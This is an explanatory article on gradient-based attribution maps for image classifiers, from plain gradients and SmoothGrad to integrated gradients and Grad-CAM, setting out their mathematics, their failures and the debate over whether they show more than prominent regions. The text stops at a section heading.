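# Gradient-based attribution maps (Grad-CAM, integrated gradients): how they fail and whether they show more than prominent regions

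## What an attribution map is and why the method spread

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a picture that colours the parts of an input according to how much each part contributed to a neural network's output. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the map for that label has a score for every pixel or region, usually drawn as a layer of colour over the photograph. Most of the common methods use the gradient, a quantity that the software for training neural networks already computes. The two best known are integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Attribution maps are among the most common tools for explaining image classifiers. Critics object that some of them barely depend on what the network learned, that they highlight whatever stands out in the picture, or that they mark a place without showing what about it mattered.

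### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so the network starts from 150,528 numbers.

Most of these methods were developed for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, a grid of numbers. Each filter is a block of weights, often three by three, and at every position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative sum with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The grid of activations that one filter produces is called a feature map, and its values are high wherever the image contains the pattern the filter responds to. The next layer runs its own filters over all of these feature maps. Early layers tend to respond to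 edges and deeper ones to more complex patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to the visualisations in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013).

The last layers combine the feature maps into one number for each class, called the class score or logit and written $S_c$ for class $c$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods usually work on the class score because, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen. A map of the "dog" probability could therefore highlight pixels that affect only the "cat" score.

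### The plain gradient

The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel measures how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Training software computes the same kind of gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to find how the output depends on each weight. Making a map uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation down to the pixels.

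Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, in which the size of a pixel's weight directly gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear. Very close to one particular image $I_0$, however, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score at $I_0$. A colour pixel has three such derivatives, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

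$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|_{I = I_0}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $k$ is the colour channel. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Taking the absolute value discards the gradient's sign, so evidence for the class and evidence against it look alike. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) gave this as their reason for leaving the map out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

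Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, so they used them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants had to draw a box around the object in each picture. They took the highest-scoring pixels, used a colour segmentation program to extend that region over the rest of the object, and drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test set, while the winner failed on 29.9%. But Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network on class labels alone, and it still beat their fully supervised entry from the year before, which used older methods and failed on 50.0%. So these maps do tend to land on the object. However, the challenge compared them with the object's position, and a network may well rely on pixels elsewhere, such as the grass behind a cow.

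### Four variants

Plain gradient maps look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the picture that seem irrelevant. Researchers have proposed many refinements, and four of them appear often in later experiments. Gradient times input and SmoothGrad leave the backward pass unchanged, while guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation change its rules.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel:

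$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The method comes from *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which justifies it on the grounds that the product approximates how much the output would change if the pixel were set to zero. This differs from sensitivity, which the gradient alone measures. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for one investment and 10 for the other, regardless of the amounts invested. If the investor puts 1,000 into $x_1$ and 10 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes 1,050 and $x_2$ only 100, although an extra pound in $x_2$ would earn far more than one in $x_1$.

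**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the same image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{1}^{n} M_c\left(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced it after following the derivatives at a single pixel while they altered an image so slightly that no person could see the change. The derivatives swung widely even though the network classified every version correctly. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the value at one point. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well in their trials, and beyond about 50 copies they saw little further change. They judged the results by eye, since they knew of no ground truth for such maps, and they left open the possibility that the graininess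 is real, meaning that scattered pixels do matter to the network.

**Guided backpropagation** alters what happens at each ReLU. In ordinary backpropagation a ReLU lets the gradient through if its own input was positive when the network processed the image, and blocks it otherwise. The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, an earlier visualisation method, ignores that input and blocks the gradient whenever the gradient itself is negative. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. In the notation of *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), the signal $R^l$ below a ReLU follows from the signal $R^{l+1}$ above it by

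$$R^l = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbb{1}_{x^l > 0} \cdot R^{l+1}\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{x^l > 0}$ is 1 if the ReLU's input was positive and 0 if not. Four small cases show how the rules differ:

| Input to the ReLU | Gradient from above | Plain gradient passes on | Deconvolutional network passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
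| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced the method to remove the influence of neurons that lower the activation one wants to visualise. The paper acknowledges that the result is not a true gradient "but rather an imputed version". Smilkov and colleagues found that the method produced the sharpest pictures of those they compared, but that it was prone to failure on images with a uniform background and was the weakest at telling apart two objects in one photograph.

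**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, works backwards with shares of the score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a fixed stock of "relevance" and divide it among the units of the layer below, then divide those shares again, until they reach the pixels. A unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ sends to each unit $i$ beneath it

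$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \cdot \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. Suppose $k$ holds relevance 6 and had received contributions of 4 and −1 from two units below. The contributions sum to 3, so one unit gets 6 × 4/3 = 8 and the other gets 6 × (−1/3) = −2. The total is still 6. Bach and colleagues made this conservation the defining condition of the method, but they also showed that it guarantees little by itself. They constructed a rule that preserves the total perfectly and gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so that no pixel could ever count against it.

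LRP is closely related to the gradient, although it looks quite different. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version, which adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient. This modified gradient uses the ratio of output to input at every nonlinearity instead of the derivative. For a ReLU, both the ratio and the derivative are 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, this version of LRP therefore gives the same map as gradient times input and has the same faults.

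### Maps that look right and maps that are right

A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it looks sensible to a person. A map can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a "ball detector" whose score is the average brightness of the picture has the same gradient at every pixel. If it is given a photograph of a white ball on a black background, with black stored as 0 and white as 1, gradient times input multiplies the photograph by that constant and produces a dimmer copy of it, a disc on black. A viewer could easily conclude that the detector had found the ball. But the score doesn't depend on shape, and brightening a pixel in the far corner would raise it exactly as much as brightening one on the ball.

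Smilkov and colleagues warned of this effect in real maps, where an edge in the photograph can appear in the map even if the gradients have none. They also described the opposite mistake. If black is stored as 0 and the picture shows a black ball on white, multiplying by the input can never highlight the ball, even if the classifier recognises it.

Someone who sees only the map cannot tell these situations apart. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) make the same point about dental X-rays in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*: an anatomically plausible heatmap can make a model seem more credible without showing that the highlighted region influenced its output. Of the 61 studies they reviewed, 27 evaluated their explanations only qualitatively.

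### Why the maps spread

Much of the appeal is speed. One forward pass and one backward pass give every pixel a score. The obvious alternative is to cover part of the image, run the network again and record how far its output score falls, which takes a new run for every part. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, cite an elaborate method of this kind that needed 70 minutes per image on average, even on a graphics processor. SmoothGrad with 50 copies needs 50 backward passes, which is still fast by comparison. However, Ancona and colleagues observe that the result of a backward pass is hard to relate to any particular change in the output, whereas covering a patch measures such a change directly.

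Attribution maps also don't require retraining the network, so a team can add one to a finished model in an afternoon. Bach and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier that others had already trained. The plain gradient requires only the image and the class, with no boxes or outlines around objects.

An attribution map is a picture, so a radiologist or a judge can look at a red patch over a lung without knowing what a derivative is. But the map is slightly harder to interpret than it looks, because someone has to decide how to turn numbers into colours, and Smilkov and colleagues found that these decisions strongly affect the impression a map gives. A few pixels often have gradients far above the rest, and unless these are capped, for instance at the 99th percentile, the map can come out almost entirely black.

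Researchers who explain medical imaging models often use Grad-CAM. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of three-dimensional scans and found that Grad-CAM and its variants were the most frequently used family of methods. Most of the studies whose networks processed a whole volume still presented the explanation in two-dimensional views, and few measured the quality of their maps. In the review of dental studies, Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method. Both reviews looked for papers that included explanations, so they show which methods researchers choose when they explain a model, but not how often they explain one. In two other reviews, most studies used no explanation method. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies used one, 31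 of them Grad-CAM, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 40 of 213 did.

The methods have also spread beyond the networks they were designed for. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) covers 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a similar method to vision transformers, a newer type of image model that divides a picture into patches and relates the patches to one another. In their survey of interpretability research, Barez and colleagues call attribution methods "scalable and widely used" and recommend them for debugging and first checks, but not as the sole evidence where safety depends on how a model works inside.

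### Two complaints in one phrase

Critics often say that attribution maps highlight "only prominent regions". The phrase covers two complaints, and they need different evidence.

One complaint is that even when a map correctly highlights a region that matters to the model, it doesn't show what about the region matters. Fayaz, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* that a map of a medical image can locate an area of interest without revealing whether its colour, texture or shape drove the decision. Two networks could have identical maps over the same mole, even though one responds to its irregular border and the other to its dark colour.

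The other complaint is that the map is not faithful to the network because it marks whatever is visually salient, meaning bright spots, strong contrast and sharp edges, and would mark much the same things for a network that had learned something quite different. Attribution maps are also called saliency maps, which adds to the confusion because in the study of human vision a "saliency map" shows where people's eyes go first. The brightness detector above fails in this way. Experiments are needed to tell whether trained networks and the more careful methods do too.

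There are four competing views on what to do about these complaints. Defenders of integrated gradients hold that an attribution should satisfy explicit mathematical requirements, and that averaging gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one satisfies them. Defenders of Grad-CAM prefer a coarser map, built from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, because it distinguishes classes and people can use it. Advocates of concept explanations argue that showing a location is not enough, and want explanations in terms a person can name, such as stripes or dirt. Others favour testing the model directly by changing the image or the training data and measuring what happens to the output. They would treat any map as at most a suggestion of what to test.

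## The case for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients of a network's output over a series of images that runs from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the image being explained. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They argued that attribution methods should be judged by the properties they provably have, because experiments on maps are too hard to interpret.

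Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no experiment that separates a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the image. If deleting the highest-scored pixels lowers the class score, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may never have been trained on images with missing pixels. Comparing the map with a box drawn around the object is no more reliable, since the model may use the background. In one of their examples, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the map also marked the leaf. A proof at least rules out the method as the cause of a bad map.

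### Saturation

Their simplest example is a network with one input and the output

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input. Both methods assign $x$ zero attribution, although it is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

This problem, known as saturation, also occurs in large networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, as a black picture brightens into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises while the picture is still very dark, then barely changes. The gradient at the full-brightness photograph can therefore be small even for pixels the network relies on heavily.

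Integrated gradients covers the climb as well as the plateau. For pixel $i$ of an input $x$, with baseline $x'$ and network output $F$, the attribution is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, every pixel's value changes at a constant rate from its baseline to its final value. The integral is the average gradient with respect to pixel $i$ along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in the pixel's value. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. The pixel's value changes by 2, so the attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the whole change in the output.

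In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

Five steps give 0.8 in the example and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The attributions should add up to the change in output, so a user can compare their sum with that change and add steps if the two differ.

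### What the axioms rule out

The paper calls its required properties axioms. Most earlier methods, including DeepLIFT, break at least one of them. DeepLIFT is related to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and compares each activation with its value at a baseline.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of a method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | Plain gradient, guided backpropagation |
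| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | LRP, DeepLIFT |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | An edge detector run over the photograph |
| Linearity | If one network's output is a weighted sum of two others', so are its attributions | The absolute value of the gradient |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline | Gradient times input |
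| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values in the input, and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions | A path that moves one of the two features first |

Implementation invariance needs an example. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

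Their inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and there both networks output 0, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ both output 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both cases. The basic LRP rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Training might arrive at either set of weights by accident, and an explanation of what the network computes shouldn't depend on which. (A version of LRP that reserves a share for the constant −1 gives 3 and −1 for both networks. It passes this test, but the attributions to the two inputs then add up to 2 instead of 1.)

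The network $f$ also shows how guided backpropagation breaks sensitivity. With $x_1$ fixed at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. But the backpropagated signal that reaches $x_2$ is never positive, so guided backpropagation always scores $x_2$ at zero, and the map omits evidence against the class.

Because of completeness, each attribution can be read as a share of the network's score. In a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given target, for example, Sundararajan and colleagues attributed 46% of one molecule's score to pairs of bonded atoms and −3% to all other pairs. They also used attributions to find faults. In a related chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture that made the network treat such atoms alike. Another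 network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a retina photograph, the edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, which suggests that the network was responding to the boundary. A signed map can therefore show slightly more than a location, although Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

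### How far the axioms single out one method

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is nearly the only method that satisfies the axioms. A path method integrates the gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, and integrated gradients is the path method that uses a straight line. They claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that among methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients also satisfies symmetry.

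Sundararajan and colleagues made an exception for averages over several paths. The best known is the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, the smaller number, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. They admitted that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection was the amount of computation, since the pixels of a 100-by-100 image can be switched in 10,000! possible orders.

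Both parts of the claim were false as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, traced the first error to a theorem borrowed from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project. The theorem covers cases where the cost never falls when someone demands more and nobody's share is negative. A class score can fall when a pixel brightens, so the theorem doesn't apply. Attributions computed along paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms.

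Such paths can give absurd results. Suppose $F = x_1 x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). A path could reach (1, 1) through (1, 0), then circle the square through (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) before ending at (1, 1) again. Integrating along it gives $x_1$ an attribution of −1 and $x_2$ an attribution of 2. The total is correct, but the negative attribution makes no sense because raising $x_1$ never lowers the product anywhere in the square. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may receive a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. This permits only methods whose paths never double back, and averages of those methods.

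The other error concerns symmetry, which constrains a path only when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value. Otherwise the path may bend. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, gave a curved path that satisfies the definition, though they called it artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that other sets of axioms do single out integrated gradients. For example, among paths that never double back, only the straight line satisfies both symmetry and the rule that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must leave its attribution unchanged.

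A corrected version of the uniqueness claim holds, but it needs more assumptions than the original paper stated, and someone who accepted the original assumptions could reasonably reject the added ones. Proving uniqueness also doesn't establish that the axioms are enough to prevent misleading attributions, and a later theorem shows that complete and linear methods can still produce them.

### Choosing the baseline

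Completeness holds for every baseline, so the axioms leave that choice to the user. The choice matters because each attribution is multiplied by $(x_i - x'_i)$. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients, like gradient times input, gives black objects no importance. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a blackbird. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the same problem outside images, using a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading and the baseline are both 0, blood sugar gets no importance, although a reading of 0 would be fatal.

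A white baseline hides white pixels instead, and any other single colour has the same problem. The paper goes through several alternatives:

- One can set each pixel as far as possible from its actual value. No pixel then goes missing, but the baseline is a kind of negative that still contains much of the original picture.
- A blurred copy looks more like missing information. It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, however, so fine detail gets extra weight.
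- Random noise has neither fault, but some of its pixels will match the picture by chance, so one has to average over many noise images.
- Expected gradients, a variant of the method, averages over real training images. It needs more samples before the totals agree.

The paper compared the baselines using a deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them. Deleting a pixel, like choosing a baseline, requires deciding what "missing" looks like, so the test may favor baselines that match its own deletion method. The paper does not name a best baseline.

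One of its demonstrations does have a known answer. The researchers altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the label, trained a network to over 99% accuracy, and confirmed that the network depended on the corner patch by removing it. Expected gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the corner. An edge detector highlighted the digit, which looks more sensible but is wrong because the network relied on the corner.

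Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, compared baselines on two sets of photographs and on retina scans. They scored each map by how well it ranked the pixels inside human annotations above the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The figures for ordinary integrated gradients were:

| Images | Black baseline | Black and white, averaged | Two random baselines, averaged |
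|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Open Images photographs | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Retina scans | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

The black baseline scored worst on photographs and best on retinal images, so a default that suits one kind of image may not suit another. But the score measures agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. An edge detector that ignores the model scored 0.606 on Open Images, higher than integrated gradients with any of the three baselines.

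Another proposal is to drop the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that it carries the picture's structure into the map. Rahman, Lewis and Plis (2022), in *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients*, argued that leaving it out resolves the baseline problem. That seems too strong to me as a general claim, because the gradients still come from a path that starts at the baseline. Dropping the factor also gives up completeness, and the saturation example would yield 1/2 instead of 1.

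### Choosing the path

Maps from integrated gradients often have specks of colour far from the object. Kapishnikov and colleagues traced part of this noise to the straight-line path. They compared the output's rate of change along this path with the size of the full gradient at each point. In one example, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradient stayed large. Changes in individual pixels were raising and lowering the output, and these effects cancelled in the total. Completeness constrains only that total, so irrelevant pixels can keep sizeable attributions of opposite sign. Each pixel's errors also accumulate along the path, because gradients at different points tend to be similar.

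Their fix, guided integrated gradients, lets the model influence the path. At each step, the algorithm takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final value and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients towards the input, leaving those with larger gradients for later steps. The path still ends at the input, and completeness still holds.

With a black baseline, the new path raised the agreement score from 0.655 to 0.712 on ImageNet and from 0.557 to 0.630 on Open Images, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.619 on retina scans. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the retina score to 0.863 and slightly lowered the scores on photographs.

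Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran a test that needs no human annotation. A path that starts at a picture, passes through two random points and returns to the picture has no net change to explain, so they argued that every pixel's true attribution should be zero. Over 10,000 such loops, the guided method's mean squared error was between about a fifth and a quarter of the ordinary method's on two of three networks, and just over a quarter on the third. This is good evidence that the guided method is less noisy, but it could still miss what the model uses. A drawback of the guided path is that it depends on the model, so linearity no longer follows automatically, and a computer can't process the steps for one picture in parallel.

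In *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) object to any use of long paths. They argue that most points on such paths lie outside the range of inputs for which the model's behaviour is meaningful, so the gradients there are uninformative. They count a point as outside that range if the model no longer makes its original decision there, and they keep their own calculation close to the input. Their method improved on its competitors by an average of 38% in a test that inserts the highest-scored pixels first. But a defender of integrated gradients can answer that the change from "no goldfinch" to "goldfinch" is what needs explaining. In the saturation example, a calculation that stays near $x = 2$ and stops short of 1 covers only the flat part of the function.

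### How defenders justify a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues start from the idea that people blame a cause by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents that absence. They ask for a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the image's score. The baseline should also contain no signal. Otherwise, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero and use it as the baseline for a picture of an elephant, and the map would then include features of the microscope. A black image and an image of noise both meet these conditions, though black may give cleaner edges.

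On this view, a black pixel scores zero because it adds nothing to an empty picture. The reply works only if the network also treats black as empty, and for the blackbird it does not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological" for this reason. It also describes baselines that the user chooses for the output the network gives on them, such as an image of another class. A map made with such a baseline addresses a narrower question, for example why the network chose "crow" over "goldfinch", and two maps with different baselines can differ without either being wrong. This is probably the best defence available, but it works only if the reader knows which baseline produced the map.

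Researchers were still revising the choice of baseline and the choice of path in 2025 and 2026. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the accumulated gradient from the distance to the baseline, so that researchers can examine each one alone. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples baselines along the path to reduce the dependence on a single one. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a geodesic, the shortest path under a distance measure derived from the model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces the image's main structure first and its detail later.

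Other methods aim to keep the path among realistic inputs. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) deals with genetic data, where a straight line passes through combinations of variants that no one in the data has. Rounding each variant to a valid value can still produce a combination that nobody carries, so the method builds its path from the genotypes of real people in the cohort. No such real examples lie between a black frame and a particular photograph of a goldfinch, so some image methods use a generative model to create the intermediate images. This can change what the map explains. In the version that *FRInGe* (2026) tested for comparison, the path ended at the generative model's reconstruction of the photograph instead of the photograph itself.

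## The case for Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients scores individual pixels. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) scores the cells of a much coarser grid, often 14 by 14, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Its defenders accept the loss of detail because the maps distinguish classes and are easy to read.

### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the predecessor of Grad-CAM, class activation mapping or CAM, for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each feature map into a single number, a step known as global average pooling. One linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight for the class and adds up the products. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column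 $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in a map, $w^c_k$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant. The class score is then

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right) = b_c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The second form only changes the order of addition, but it splits the score by location. The inner sum is the class activation map:

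$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

For example, a feature map that responds to floppy ears has high values where the ears are and probably a large weight for "dog", so the Grad-CAM map for "dog" is high there too.

The drawback is that the network has to end in a particular way, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers of standard networks, add the pooling step and retrain. This made the networks slightly less accurate. With five guesses per image, classification error rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGG and from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet. But the maps located objects better than the plain gradient did. On the 2014 ImageNet localisation test, the modified GoogLeNet failed on 42.9% of images, against 46.4% for the gradient method. Zhou and colleagues lowered the modified GoogLeNet's failure rate to 37.1% by tuning how they drew the boxes.

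Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to retrain. In place of the linear layer's weights they used gradients, which are available for any network that one can train by backpropagation. To make a map for class $c$, one runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, and averages the gradients within each map:

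$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This gives one weight per feature map. The weighted maps are then added together, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero:

$$L_c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right)$$

The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between cells. Backpropagation stops at the chosen layer, so computing a map takes one forward pass and only part of a backward pass.

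Grad-CAM applies a ReLU because areas with negative totals tend to belong to other classes in the picture. Without it, the localisation error with one guess per image rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Its filters respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects, and its feature maps still preserve position, which later fully connected layers discard. The earlier the layer, the worse its map located the object.

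### The evidence for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a map that distinguishes between classes, which guided backpropagation does poorly. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". The method also works for other outputs, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question. One network was asked the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, and it answered "red". The map for that answer covered the lower, red part of the hydrant, while the map for "yellow" covered the cap.

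On ImageNet, Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM, without retraining. With one guess per image, it failed on 56.5% of images, against 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for the plain gradient. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better, failing on 45.1% against 46.4% for Grad-CAM. Like those for the plain gradient, these figures measure only agreement with the object's position. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) object to any use of such scores to judge an explanation.

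One of the original experiments compared the maps with the network's behaviour. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches in 2,510 images and measured how far the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM was therefore better at identifying the patches that affected the score, but a correlation of 0.254 is low, and covering a patch has side effects.

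The studies with people used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. In one study, 43 online workers looked at maps without the photographs and chose which of two objects each map depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation; guessing would give about 50%. In another study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction and rated which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, they favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The improvement is real but small, and the workers may have preferred the tidier pictures.

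The most persuasive example is a network that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. Its accuracy fell to 82% on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, which led the researchers to suspect that the network was using gender. They counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps prompted a useful check, but they showed only that the face mattered. The researchers also needed the pattern of errors and the image counts to conclude that gender was the problem.

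Another demonstration is harder to interpret. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered the photograph of the cat and dog until the network assigned "airliner" a probability of more than 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals, which the researchers presented as evidence of robustness. But the network now assigned "boxer" a probability of about $10^{-20}$. Software usually rescales each map to give its highest value the brightest colour, so a bright patch doesn't show that the network assigned the class a high probability.

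### What averaging loses

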